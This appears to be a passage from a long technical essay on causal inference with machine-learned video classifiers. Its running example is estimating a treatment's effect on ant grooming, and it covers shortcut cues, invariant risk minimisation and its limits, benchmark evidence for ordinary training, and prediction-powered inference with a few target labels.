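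The last step holds for every y only if the outcome is recoverable. To see this, suppose E[E[Y | X] | Y] = Y. Multiplying both sides by Y and averaging gives

E[(E[Y | X])²] = E[Y²]

The right side minus the left side is the average of Var(Y | X). This average must therefore be zero, so the measurement X determines the outcome Y.

The first version of the paper assumed this, which makes the last step correct. The published version assumes only similarity, a weaker condition under which the theorem is false as stated.

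Sufficiency can conflict with the condition when the outcome is noisy and the settings are visible. If the drop helps to predict grooming in ambiguous training frames, a sufficient representation has to include it. The representation then generally differs between treated and control ants with the same outcome, which violates the condition. The two requirements are compatible when the outcome is recoverable, because the drop adds no information about grooming if the ants are clearly visible.

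The first two steps of the proof are still useful because they show that the average prediction for a given outcome is the same in every arm of the target as it was in training, so the model's errors are non-differential. For a binary outcome, Rambachan and colleagues' division can then recover the true effect, as long as the model's average prediction in the labelled experiment differs between the two outcomes. This correction doesn't require similarity, sufficiency or a Bayes-optimal h. A model that meets the condition could therefore give correct effects even for ambiguous frames. Cadei and colleagues use the average predictions without this correction.

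### Do weights matter to a model that fits every frame?

One objection to weighting is that a large network may fit all its training frames. If the loss on every frame is close to zero, multiplying some losses by 2.65 and others by 0.29 hardly changes the total.

The size of the margins makes this more precise. With the loss e^(−margin), a weight w has the same effect as reducing the frame's margin by ln w:

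w × e^(−margin) = e^(−(margin − ln w))

The weights of the two kinds of treated frame differ by a factor of 9, which is roughly equivalent to a margin difference of ln 9, or about 2.2. This matters while the margins are around 1 or 2, but not once they reach 50. The max-margin classifier, which linear models approach after very long training, does not depend on the weights as long as none is zero.

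Sagawa and colleagues' results with celebrity photographs support the objection. Their largest networks did much worse on the worst group than the smallest did, even though all four groups had the same total weight.

But few people train a model indefinitely, and the weights on the examples affect training from the start. In Nagarajan and colleagues' model with one signal and one cue, weights that balance the cue keep its influence at exactly zero throughout training. Weighting also appeared to help the large X-ray networks, in combination with a penalty on large parameters that also keeps the margins small. For the ants, Cadei and colleagues trained only a small head on a fixed encoder, for 15 passes through the data, and ambiguous frames are harder to fit. The objection is therefore more serious for a large network trained from scratch until it makes no errors than for the ant models.

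### What a model loses by ignoring a setting

A setting can carry real information about the outcome. If the treatment affects the ants in the same way in both experiments, the drop is good evidence, and a model that ignores it makes larger errors. Veitch and colleagues note that counterfactual invariance excludes any part of the input that the setting affects, even one that would be useful in every domain. Their proof that the best invariant model also has the smallest worst-case loss assumes that the excluded parts add no information about the outcome once Z and the rest of the input are known, and that every setting in the training data occurs with at least two outcomes.

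Cadei and colleagues' condition applies only to the final representation, not to the steps that produce it. A network may use the lighting to tell a shadow from a second ant, as long as its final representation contains no information about how bright the light was.

The condition still removes some useful information. Suppose touching heads are a 95% reliable signal in bright light and an 80% reliable one in dim light. A good model would be more confident in bright light, but its representation would then depend on the lighting. To satisfy the condition, it would have to treat bright frames as no more reliable than dim ones.

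Deconfounded ERM does not go that far. It stops the settings from predicting the outcome, but the model can still use them to judge how reliable a signal is. This preserves information, but it can also leave a false effect. Suppose the signal is 95% reliable for control ants and 80% reliable for treated ants, because the drop obscures their mouthparts. The weighted model learns to predict 95% or 5% for control ants and 80% or 20% for treated ants. If both groups groom in 20% of target frames, the results are:

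| Arm | True share of grooming | Share of frames with a positive signal | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 20% | 32% | 39.2% |
| Control | 20% | 23% | 25.7% |

The model estimates an effect of 13.5 points when the true effect is zero. A representation that satisfied the condition would give both arms the same average. The theorem is about representations that satisfy the condition, so it does not guarantee that deconfounded ERM will produce one, even when the outcomes are recoverable.

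### Correcting the picture instead of the training

A cue can also shift the features themselves, and then balanced training data are not enough. *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) shows this for linear models. Suppose an encoder produces a single score that averages 1 for grooming frames and 0 for others, but a drop lowers the score by 0.3 in both. A model that uses this score as its prediction will underestimate grooming by 30 percentage points in the treated arm, even if the drop and grooming were unrelated in its training data.

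Chaibub Neto proposes regressing each feature on the outcome and the setting in the training data, then subtracting the setting's contribution from the features in both datasets. In this example, that means adding 0.3 to every treated ant's score. The method requires the target dataset's settings, which an experimenter usually knows, but not its outcomes.

He tested this in 1,000 simulations with ten features and one confounder. The covariance between the confounder and the outcome was 0.8 in training and ranged from 0.8 to −0.8 in the test sets. The corrected model's error stayed the same across the test sets as long as the outcome's variance did, but the error changed for models for which only the training data had been corrected.

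The method assumes that the drop and the grooming contribute separately to the score, so it could work even if treated ants never groomed in training. The frames without grooming would show what the drop does, and the control ants would show what grooming does. However, the effects may not be additive in the numbers from an image encoder, and Chaibub Neto calls the reliance on linearity an important drawback.

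A newer method edits the input. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to rewrite a text with each possible value of the shortcut. For example, it changes the names and pronouns in a biography before asking a language model for the person's occupation. It then averages the predictions over the rewritten versions. The method doesn't require labelled data or retraining the original model.

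For the ants, this would mean training with ERM on each frame both with and without a drop. With equal weights, the prediction would be (30.8% + 80%)/2 = 55.4% for touching heads and 11.4% for heads apart. Matton and colleagues prove that predictions made with fixed weights rank examples as well as the best predictor that ignores the shortcut, but generally give the wrong probabilities. The best weights are the probabilities of each shortcut value given the rest of the content. With these weights, the predictions would be 63.2% and 9.7%, the same as for a model trained on both groups when the treatment leaves no drop.

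Either version would remove the false effect in the earlier example, because treated and control ants with the same posture would get the same prediction. But a true effect would shrink to 26% of its size with equal weights and 32% with the best weights, so the division described above would still be needed.

In tests with six language models and two text benchmarks, a procedure that chose between equal and estimated weights did better than other methods that work without retraining, and often nearly as well as models trained on balanced data. The theory assumes that every shortcut value occurs with both labels in the training data and that the edited texts could have occurred there. If the training data showed no treated ants grooming, adding a drop to a grooming frame would produce a kind of picture the model had never seen.

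All of these methods require someone to identify the setting beforehand. Makar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using tools that show which parts of an image influence a prediction to look for suspicious features. Deconfounded ERM can include several settings at once, but only recorded ones, and each additional setting leaves fewer frames for each combination of settings. In an experiment with five batches and nine positions, each combination is a single video.

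Other methods rely on differences between several training environments. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) takes this approach to anticausal problems and reports accuracy of about 99% on two synthetic versions of the handwritten digits. A team with one labelled experiment would first have to divide it into environments, for instance by batch.

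## Do invariance methods beat ordinary training across datasets?

A team that can't name the misleading cue in advance can still look for it by comparing *environments*. These are parts of the training data collected under different conditions, such as batches of ants filmed on different days. If a cue correlates with grooming in one batch but not in another, a model that relies on it will behave differently in the two. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and variance risk extrapolation (vREx) turn this idea into training objectives, but neither has reliably beaten ERM on standard benchmarks.

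### Invariant risk minimisation on coloured digits

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, look for a representation φ with one prediction head h that is the best possible in every training environment:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(h(φ(X))), provided that h is the best head for φ in every environment e

Rₑ is the expected loss in environment e. With squared error or log loss, the condition means that E[Y | φ(X) = r] is the same in all environments where the representation r occurs.

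They tested this on Colored MNIST, which is simpler than the CausalMNIST of Cadei and colleagues. Digits from 0 to 4 get the label 0, and digits from 5 to 9 get the label 1. The team then flipped a random 25% of the labels and coloured the images so that, in training, red usually went with label 1 and green with label 0. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. From these figures, the probability that an image of a digit from 5 to 9 has the label 1 is:

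| Environment | If the digit is red | If the digit is green | Ignoring colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 92.3% | 42.9% | 75% |
| Second training environment | 96.4% | 25.0% | 75% |
| Test environment | 25.0% | 96.4% | 75% |

ERM pools the two training environments, so its best estimate of the probability that the label is 1 is 94.4% for a red 7 and 34.6% for a green 7. It therefore labels the green 7 as 0, because the colour outweighs the digit. These figures follow from an idealised version with two binary features that Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) analyse in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* IRM can't use the colour in this way, since the best prediction for a green 7 differs between the training environments. If the representation contains only the digit, the best prediction for a 7 is 75% in both.

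In the experiment, the ERM network was 87.4% accurate in training and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM was 70.8% accurate in training and 66.9% in the test environment. A network trained only on greyscale images reached 73.0% on the test. The flipped labels limit any model that ignores colour to 75%.

The exact objective is hard to solve, because checking the condition requires finding the best head for each environment. The experiment therefore used a simpler version, IRMv1:

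minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(g) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·g) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

This multiplies the model's output by a number w and penalises the model if changing w from 1 would lower the loss in any environment. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

### Variance risk extrapolation

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalise differences in the losses themselves:

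minimise Σₑ Rₑ(g) + β × Var(R₁(g), …, Rₘ(g))

Here m is the number of environments, and β = 0 gives ERM. If the loss on the coloured digits is the error rate, a rule based on colour has losses of 0.20 and 0.10 in the two training environments, which add up to 0.30 and have a variance of 0.0025. A rule based on the digit has a loss of 0.25 in both, which gives a sum of 0.50 and a variance of 0. The digit rule therefore has the lower objective when β exceeds 0.20/0.0025 = 80. With its usual loss, vREx reached 68.7% accuracy on the test environment, slightly more than IRM.

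Equal losses are not always desirable. If a high rim makes one batch of ants harder to see, even a perfect method will make more mistakes on that batch, and vREx can equalise the losses only by doing worse on the clear batches. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They found that IRM did better than vREx when some environments were noisier than others, but vREx did better when the mix of images also differed between environments, for example in the share of each digit.

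### Cues that behave the same in every environment

Now suppose that the colour matches the label in 80% of images in both training environments, so the first row of the table applies to both. A representation that includes the colour satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower loss than one that leaves it out, so IRM keeps the colour. The colour rule has the same loss in both environments, so vREx has no variance to penalise. Both methods make the same mistake as ERM if the colours reverse in the test.

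For the ants, comparing batches could therefore expose the pen lines as a shortcut, because random assignment puts different treatments in the same position from batch to batch. The comparison would not reveal that a drop of liquid on the treated ants is also a shortcut. If the treatment works the same way throughout the training experiment, the drop is associated with less grooming in every batch, and that association changes only when another team tests a new treatment.

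Using the two treatment arms as environments doesn't help IRM either. In the running example, treated ants groom in 10% of training frames and control ants in 50%. When heads touch, the probability of grooming is 30.8% in the treated arm and 80% in the control arm, so a representation of the heads alone violates IRM's condition. Adding the drop satisfies it, because frames with a drop occur in only one arm and can't be compared across arms. IRM would therefore reject the genuine signal on its own but accept it together with the cue, and ERM also uses both.

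The difficulty is that grooming is more common in one arm than in the other, which is a prior shift. Colored MNIST avoids this because half of the images have each label in every environment. The condition φ(X) ⊥ Z | Y allows the outcome to become more or less common. Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching representations within each label could also solve Colored MNIST, but would fail if the mix of digits changed between environments. So the right invariance depends on what differs between the environments.

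Both methods also fail when some combinations of treatment and behaviour are missing from the training data. If treated ants never groom in any training batch, the rule "no grooming if there is a drop" can have zero loss in every batch. Its losses are then equal across batches, which satisfies vREx, and no head could lower them, which satisfies IRM. This may be why IRM and vREx removed so little of ERM's bias on CausalMNIST.

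### How many environments are enough?

Even if a cue's link with the outcome varies, there may be too few environments to rule the cue out. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study this problem with unlimited data from each environment. In their model, some features have the same relationship with the label in every environment, while the relationship varies for d others. The input is a mixture of all these features.

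If the mixture is linear, IRM is guaranteed to find the best predictor based on stable features only if there are more environments than d, the number of unstable features. With d or fewer environments, it can lower its loss by using a combination of unstable features that works equally well in every environment. With five batches of ants as environments, IRM could therefore rule out at most four unstable features, but an image encoder may produce hundreds.

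With a non-linear mixture, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that ignores the unstable features near the training environments and uses them everywhere else. It differs from the ideal model on at most a share

exp(−d × min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8)

of the training data, where ε determines how widely the construction draws the boundary around each environment. For d = 100 and ε = 2, this is less than four examples in a million. IRMv1's penalty hardly detects the difference. But on a test environment far enough from all the training ones, the model behaves like ERM on almost every example, and it can be wrong more than 97% of the time if the correlations reverse. A network could, for instance, ignore the lighting under every lamp used in training and start relying on it under a brighter one. The same limits apply to vREx and similar objectives.

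Kamath and colleagues found a separate problem with IRMv1, which can fail even when the exact version of IRM would succeed. In their example, the digit disagrees with the label in 10% of images in every environment, and the colour disagrees in a share p that varies. Labels and predictions run from −1 to 1. Let a be the prediction for a red 7 and b the prediction for a green 7, with the opposite predictions for low digits of the opposite colour. With squared error and a very strong penalty, IRMv1 requires

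a²(0.9 − 0.8p) + b²(0.1 + 0.8p) = a(0.9 − p) + b(p − 0.1)

One solution that works for every p is a = b = 0.8, which ignores the colour. Another is a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, which relies on the colour even more than ERM does (0.938 and 0.446). If p is 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training environments, training with IRMv1 gives the second solution because its training loss is lower. At p = 0.9, that solution has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the solution that ignores the colour. Adding more training environments doesn't change the result as long as p stays below 0.28 in all of them. However, neural networks trained with IRMv1 on images built this way did about as well as those trained with ERM.

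Limited samples also cause trouble, because random variation makes every correlation differ slightly between environments. A penalty that enforces exact equality may therefore leave only a constant prediction. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports what looks like an example. One way of training IRMv1 gave a loss of 0.69 on Colored MNIST in both training and test, the same as a model that always predicts 50%. This was still better than ERM's test loss of 1.44.

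### The evidence for ERM

In the most influential comparison, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested ERM and eight other methods, including IRM but not vREx, on seven image datasets. Each dataset has several *domains*, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained on all the domains but one, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for each domain. Every method got the same 20 random attempts at finding good training settings. They ran the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks in total.

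The results depended on how the team chose among the 20 attempts. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent:

| How the team chose the settings | ERM on Colored MNIST | IRM on Colored MNIST | ERM on all seven | IRM on all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new images from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Accuracy on a training domain left out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
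| Accuracy on the test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

No method beat ERM's overall average by more than one point under any of the three procedures. With a larger network, varied training images and careful tuning, ERM also outperformed the best previously published averages on the four datasets where the team compared them, so weak competing methods don't explain its result.

IRM had a clear advantage only on Colored MNIST, and only when the team used labels from the test domain to choose the settings. On the other six datasets, the same procedure gave IRM an average of 69.0%, compared with 70.7% for ERM. Kamath and colleagues point out that the 66.9% in the original IRM experiment also came from settings chosen using the test environment. The vREx experiment reused those settings. A team whose target experiment is unlabelled can't choose settings this way. When Krueger and colleagues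 ran vREx on four of the benchmark's datasets and chose the settings using the training domains, it performed about as well as ERM and IRM.

In a dialogue at the end of their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues suggest why ERM succeeds. People usually label an image by looking at it, so the image causes the label. If everyone follows the same labelling rule and the images are clear, P(Y|X) is stable, and low training loss is a sensible goal. On this view, predicting an annotator's label from an ant video is causal prediction, even though the grooming caused the picture. The argument resembles the earlier one about recoverable outcomes and has the same limit when combinations are missing from the training data.

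Nastl and Hardt provide further evidence for ERM. On their 16 tabular tasks, models trained on all the available variables did better than models trained on only the likely causes. The causal models also did not lose less accuracy in a new domain. Recent causal methods for domain generalisation did no better than standard models trained on the likely causes. These conclusions held when Nastl and Hardt allowed for mistakes in deciding which variables were causes. They advise practitioners to train the best model they can on everything they have.

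*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) offers another interpretation. Several of the supposedly causal variables had an unstable relationship with the outcome, while some non-causal ones had a stable relationship with it. A model using all the variables could benefit from the stable ones, whatever their causal role. The study may therefore show that the assumptions behind causal prediction fail in these datasets, not that stability is useless.

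### Using an unstable cue after readjusting it

An unstable cue can even be useful if the model learns how the cue relates to the label in the target dataset. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) uses invariant predictions to exploit spurious features in this way.

The coloured digits show how it can work without any target labels. Suppose a model classifies the digits perfectly, and the team knows from training that the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time. In the test environment, 30% of the red images show a digit from 5 to 9. If a share q of the red images has the label 1, then 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.30, so q = 10% and red has become evidence for label 0. A model that uses this is right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for a model that ignores colour.

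This calculation requires the digit to be independent of the colour given the label, and equally reliable in both environments. Rambachan and colleagues use the same calculation to recover a treatment effect. For the ants, the share of grooming within each arm is already the quantity of interest, so the biologist could stop there without training the model to use the drop differently.

### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts?

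The benchmark results would be weak evidence about shortcuts if relying on a shortcut seldom lowered accuracy in the test domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that Colored MNIST is the only one of their seven datasets where the domain changes the relationship between image and label. In the other six, the domain probably changes only what the images look like.

Even on Colored MNIST, averaging over domains partly hides the failure. An ideal ERM model scores 10% when tested on the reversed domain, because it relies on colour. It scores 75% on each of the other two domains, because the training data then include the reversed domain, which makes colour useless overall, and the model relies on the digit instead. The average of the three scores is 53%, close to the 52.0% that ERM achieved in practice.

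How robust a method looks can also depend on which domains the benchmark includes. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. When colour in the new domain matched the label 70% of the time, as in an ordinary training domain, the methods still did far worse on the reversed domain than on a typical one. The gap between their worst and typical results was much smaller when colour in the new domain was mostly reversed.

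Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that ERM succeeds on many benchmarks because they lack the shifts they are supposed to test. On these benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the training distribution are also more accurate on the new one, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. Harmful shortcuts should produce the opposite pattern, because they raise accuracy in training and lower it elsewhere.

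A second paper finds that averaging may hide harmful shifts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of images on which the more accurate models did worse. Some of these groups contained more than half of the test set. Such a search will find a few unfavourable images by chance, but the size of the groups and the related content of their images make chance a less likely explanation. It is still uncertain how often such groups would occur in new datasets.

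These replies weaken the case for ERM, but they are not evidence for IRM or vREx. A benchmark without harmful shortcuts can't show that a method removes them, and the theoretical limits apply whatever the benchmark contains.

### Large pretrained models

Much of the measured progress since 2020 has come with larger pretrained encoders. ERM with a medium-sized image network scored 41.2% on DomainNet, the benchmark's hardest dataset for ERM excluding Colored MNIST. An undated leaderboard, HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Domainnet*, lists results of 62% to 65.5% for methods built on CLIP. These methods differ in both encoder and training, so the list doesn't show whether an invariance penalty would improve on ERM with the same encoder. CLIP's web images may also include many drawings and paintings, which would make the test domains closer to its training data than to the older network's.

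Salaudeen, interviewed for Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, objects to the assumption that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. Cadei and colleagues' ant test supports his caution, because ERM did badly even with pretrained encoders, but the test had only one target experiment.

### High accuracy with a wrong treatment effect

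A model can do well on a benchmark and still give a badly wrong estimate of the treatment effect if its few errors fall mostly in one arm. Two invented models illustrate this for a balanced experiment in which treated ants groom in 23.3% of frames and control ants in 20%. The true effect is 3.3 percentage points, about the size of the effect in ISTAnt.

| Model | Accuracy | Treated ants: predicted grooming | Control ants: predicted grooming | Estimated effect |
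|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses some grooming, but only in treated ants | 97% | 17.3% | 20.0% | −2.7 points |
| Mislabels a random 7% of all frames | 93% | 27.0% | 24.2% | +2.8 points |

A benchmark would rank the first model higher, although its estimate has the wrong sign. The second model makes more than twice as many mistakes, but its estimate is within half a point of the true value.

The conflict is most likely when the effect is small compared with the error rate and the errors depend on the treatment. Benchmarks can understate a problem that is rare in their images. If only 2% of test images show treated ants grooming, a model that misclassifies them all loses two percentage points of accuracy. The same failure produced a false effect of −50 points in the earlier example, where such frames made up a quarter of the footage.

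ERM can therefore have the best average accuracy across many datasets and still fail in the way that Cadei and colleagues describe. Very high accuracy would rule this out, but in a balanced experiment with a 3.3-point effect, a model would have to label more than 99.8% of the target frames correctly to guarantee that its estimate is off by less than a tenth of the effect's size, whatever the pattern of its mistakes.

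## Can the failure be detected in an unlabelled experiment?

Without labels, a biologist cannot measure the model's accuracy on new footage, either overall or in each arm. She can still compute the model's average prediction for every combination of settings. But conditional calibration requires these averages to equal the true rates of grooming, which cannot be measured without labels. Cadei and colleagues concede this in their 2025 paper, and also that nobody can verify, on an unlabelled target, the condition that deconfounded ERM tries to enforce.

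More unlabelled footage does not help detect the failure. Suppose no treated frames in training showed grooming, and half of the treated frames in the target experiment show a drop of liquid and touching heads. Suppose also that half of the target's control frames show grooming. In the treated frames, the nestmates may be grooming the treated ant or drinking the liquid. If the encoder gives both behaviours the same representation, the model makes the same predictions either way, but the true effect is 0 if the nestmates are grooming and −0.5 if they are drinking.

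Several papers prove general versions of this. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that estimating an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data requires assumptions strong enough to determine P′(Y|X), and that no single method works for every kind of change. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that more unlabelled inputs can determine P′(X) but not how the labels relate to the inputs. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) makes the same point as Johansson and colleagues' example with the square, in which two rules fit the training data equally well.

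These results require assumptions such as similarity and a stable P(X|Y,Z). Unlabelled footage can sometimes contradict the assumption that P(X|Y,Z) is stable, but it cannot confirm either assumption. A team can still run some partial checks.

### Holding out batches and treatments

Cadei and colleagues (2024) recommend validating a model on recordings from settings it was not trained on. With the newer ant footage, a team could train on four batches, estimate the effect in the fifth, and compare that estimate with the effect from the human labels, repeating this with each batch left out in turn. A model that relies on the pen lines should do noticeably worse on the batches it has not seen.

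But a batch has only nine videos, so a discrepancy may be due to chance. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), a paper on evaluating predictions on grouped data, recommends calculating uncertainty at the highest level where observations are independent, such as patients instead of their individual visits. Here that level would be the group of ants, or the whole batch if conditions vary from day to day.

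Comparing batches, like the invariance methods, cannot reveal that a drop of liquid is a shortcut. To detect that, the team would have to hold out a treatment from training. The newer experiment had two particle treatments and a control, so a model could learn from one treatment and some of the control videos, then predict the other treatment and the remaining controls. In the running example, where treated ants groom in 10% of training frames and control ants in 50%, a second treatment with the same drop but no effect would reveal the false effect of −0.33.

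But the treatment left out may resemble the one in training. If that treatment reduced grooming to 12%, the model would predict 10.3% and appear to work well. The model would still fail on a third treatment that had no effect. This check also requires at least three arms and leaves less data for training.

### Looking for the settings in the representation

Another check tests whether the representation can be used to predict the settings among frames with the same outcome. The team trains a second classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the treatment from the representation, using only the training frames that show grooming. It then does the same for the frames without grooming. The test frames should come from other batches, because the pen lines identify the treatment within a single batch.

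The probe's accuracy should be compared with the right baseline. In the running example, 83% of grooming frames come from control ants, so a probe that always predicted "control" would be right on 83% of them.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model takes a shortcut, because a pretrained encoder may represent the lamps in detail while the prediction head ignores them. Comparing the head's predictions for control and treated ants with the same behaviour is more informative. In the running example, the average prediction for ants that are grooming is 0.68 in the control group and 0.25 in the treated group, so the problem is visible in the training data.

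If treated ants never groom in training, there is nothing to compare. A weak probe may also miss information that the head can use. Even a perfect result applies only to the training experiment. Cadei and colleagues call it a bet that the condition will transfer to the target more easily than calibration would.

### Comparing positions that should not matter

The next check compares the model's average predictions at the nine grid positions in the target footage. If ants are assigned to positions at random and position does not affect their behaviour, these averages should be about the same. A model that has learned to associate position 3 with little grooming would give lower predictions there.

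The difficulty is the small number of videos. Suppose again that grooming varies between videos with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that each position has five videos. The difference between one position and the average of the other eight then has a standard error of

√(15²/5 + 15²/40) = 7.1 points

A gap of 14 points could easily be due to chance, especially with nine positions to compare. The effect in ISTAnt was only 3.3 points.

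A real gap between positions is also hard to interpret, because one corner of the grid may be warmer or brighter and the ants there may behave differently. If the model adds a fixed error at some positions, random assignment spreads that error over both arms, so it cancels out of the estimated effect on average. But this check would not reveal an error that lowers the predictions for treated ants at every position.

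### Looking for unfamiliar frames

Before filming anything new, a team can count the training videos and frames for each combination of setting and outcome to see which combinations are missing. This would show that treated ants never groomed in the training videos, but not whether they will groom in the next experiment.

Once the target footage exists, the team can measure how far it lies from the training footage. One option is the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of representations. Cadei and colleagues applied it to MAE and the other encoders in 2024. For DINOv2, the averages for the three ways of choosing labelled videos ranged from 360 to 514, with standard deviations of around 200, so the differences were not clear-cut. Because the Fréchet distance summarises whole datasets, it can also hide a small group of unusual frames.

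Measuring the distance from each target frame to its nearest training frame would be more sensitive, but between the two ant experiments it might flag almost every frame, because the lamps, rims and resolution all changed. It could also miss the frames that matter, such as those showing a grooming ant with a drop. The encoder may place such a frame close to training frames if drops and grooming are both familiar, and the frame may look completely ordinary if the encoder discards the ants' posture.

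How often familiar frames occur can also be revealing. Suppose that the treatment affects the picture only through grooming, and that grooming looks the same in both experiments. As Rambachan and colleagues show, the distribution of images in each arm is then a mixture of the training distributions with and without grooming. Take a score with these (invented) frequencies:

| Score | Grooming frames | Other frames |
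|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 70% |
| Medium | 20% | 20% |
| High | 70% | 10% |

A medium score should appear in 20% of frames, however often the ants groom. If it appears in 35% of the treated frames in the target, at least one of the assumptions is wrong. A signal with only two values is much less useful for this check. If heads touch in 80% of grooming frames and 20% of other frames, any overall share of frames with touching heads from 20% to 80% is consistent with some rate of grooming. Treated ants that only huddled together would therefore be mistaken for ants that groomed more.

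### Correcting the predictions with a few target labels

A small number of target labels measures the error directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proposed a way to use them in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The method starts from the average prediction on the unlabelled data and subtracts the average error on a random labelled subset. Applied to arm t of an experiment, this gives

θ̂ₜ = (1/Nₜ) Σ g(x̃ᵢ) − (1/nₜ) Σ (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

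The first sum is over the Nₜ unlabelled frames in the arm and the second is over the nₜ labelled ones. The estimated effect is θ̂₁ − θ̂₀, which is correct on average however bad the model is, because we can estimate the model's average error in each arm from the labelled frames.

In the running example, the model predicts 16.7% grooming for treated ants and 50% for control ants, although both groups groom in 50% of frames. With labels, we would measure an average error of about −33 percentage points for treated ants and 0 for control ants. Subtracting these errors from the predictions removes the false effect.

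Each arm needs its own correction, as Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*. The average error over both arms is −16.7 points. Adding 16.7 points to both predictions gives 33.3% and 66.7%, which corrects the overall rate of grooming but leaves the effect at −0.33.

The precision depends on how much the errors vary. If their standard deviation is 0.4 in each arm, roughly as in this example, and there are 200 independent labelled units per arm, the standard error that the correction adds to the effect is

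√(0.4²/200 + 0.4²/200) = 0.04

Even 25 labels per arm would give a standard error of 0.11, about a third the size of the false effect, so a team could detect a failure this large with about 50 labels in total. To reduce the standard error to 0.01, it would need 3,200 labels per arm.

The 200 labels per arm would also give an unbiased estimate without any model, with a standard error of 0.05 if the ants groom in half of the frames. Adding the predictions reduces the standard error only to 0.04, so the same precision requires 36% fewer labels. The gain is larger when the model is more accurate. In an earlier example, a model with 97% accuracy missed some grooming in treated ants and estimated an effect of −2.7 points instead of +3.3. With 200 labels per arm, the correction would restore the missing 6 points with a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with 4.1 for the labels alone.

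Poor predictions can make the estimate less precise than one based on the labels alone. A later version of the method, PPI++, therefore weights the predictions by how useful they are. This protection is imperfect in small samples. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ improves on n labels only if the correlation between predictions and outcomes exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for calculating in advance how many labels an experiment needs.

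### Which labels are valid

The labelled frames have to be a random sample of the target, so labels from the training experiment can't replace them, however many there are. Alsharif, Rambachan and colleagues tested this in *Causal Inference with Satellite Imagery*, using simulations of forest cover in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. With 100 to 500 labels from inside the experiment, the method's 95% intervals contained the true effect 93% to 97% of the time. Adding 1,000 labels from places with a different share of forest reduced this to between 74% and 89%.

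The ratio estimator of Rambachan and colleagues can use labels from outside the experiment. In these simulations, its standard error was 0.034 with 100 experimental labels, compared with 0.045 for the corrected predictions. But the ratio estimator assumes that forest looks the same everywhere, which the simulations guaranteed and the correction doesn't require.

The model must also not have learned from the labels used to correct its predictions, because its errors on them would look too small. In a simulation with 200 labels in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), intervals meant to contain the truth 95% of the time did so only 87% of the time when the model was fitted to the same labels. *Cross-fitting*, which divides the labels into groups and predicts each group with a model trained on the others, raised this to 94%. For ISTAnt, a model trained only on the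 newer ant footage would meet the requirement, unless someone used the ISTAnt labels to tune it.

### Why 200 frames may not be 200 units

Frames from one video tend to share their errors. If the model mistakes a shadow near the wall for a second ant, it may do so for minutes at a time, and labelling another hundred of those frames reveals little more than labelling one. If the errors within a video have a correlation of ρ, and the team labels m frames from each video, the variance grows by a factor of

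1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the 200 labelled frames in each arm come from ten videos, with 20 frames from each, and ρ is 0.5. The factor is 10.5, so the 200 frames carry about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.13 instead of 0.04.

The value of 0.5 is realistic. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, measured it for a face-recognition system that looked for the prime minister in 67,062 frames of Japanese television news. They had the correct label for every frame, so they could repeatedly hide most of the labels and check whether the resulting 95% intervals contained the true share of screen time. When the calculation treated frames as independent, the intervals did so only 25% to 54% of the time. With their new method, which allows for any dependence within a broadcast, they did so 93% to 95% of the time in all but one setting.

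The exception had labels for 5% of the broadcasts (about 113), and the figure there was 88%. ISTAnt has only 44 videos, so even these wider intervals might be too narrow.

Spreading the labels over all the broadcasts helps most when few frames are labelled. When Broska and Howes labelled 5% of the frames, concentrating the labels in whole broadcasts instead nearly doubled the typical error. With half of the frames labelled, the difference was at most 7%.

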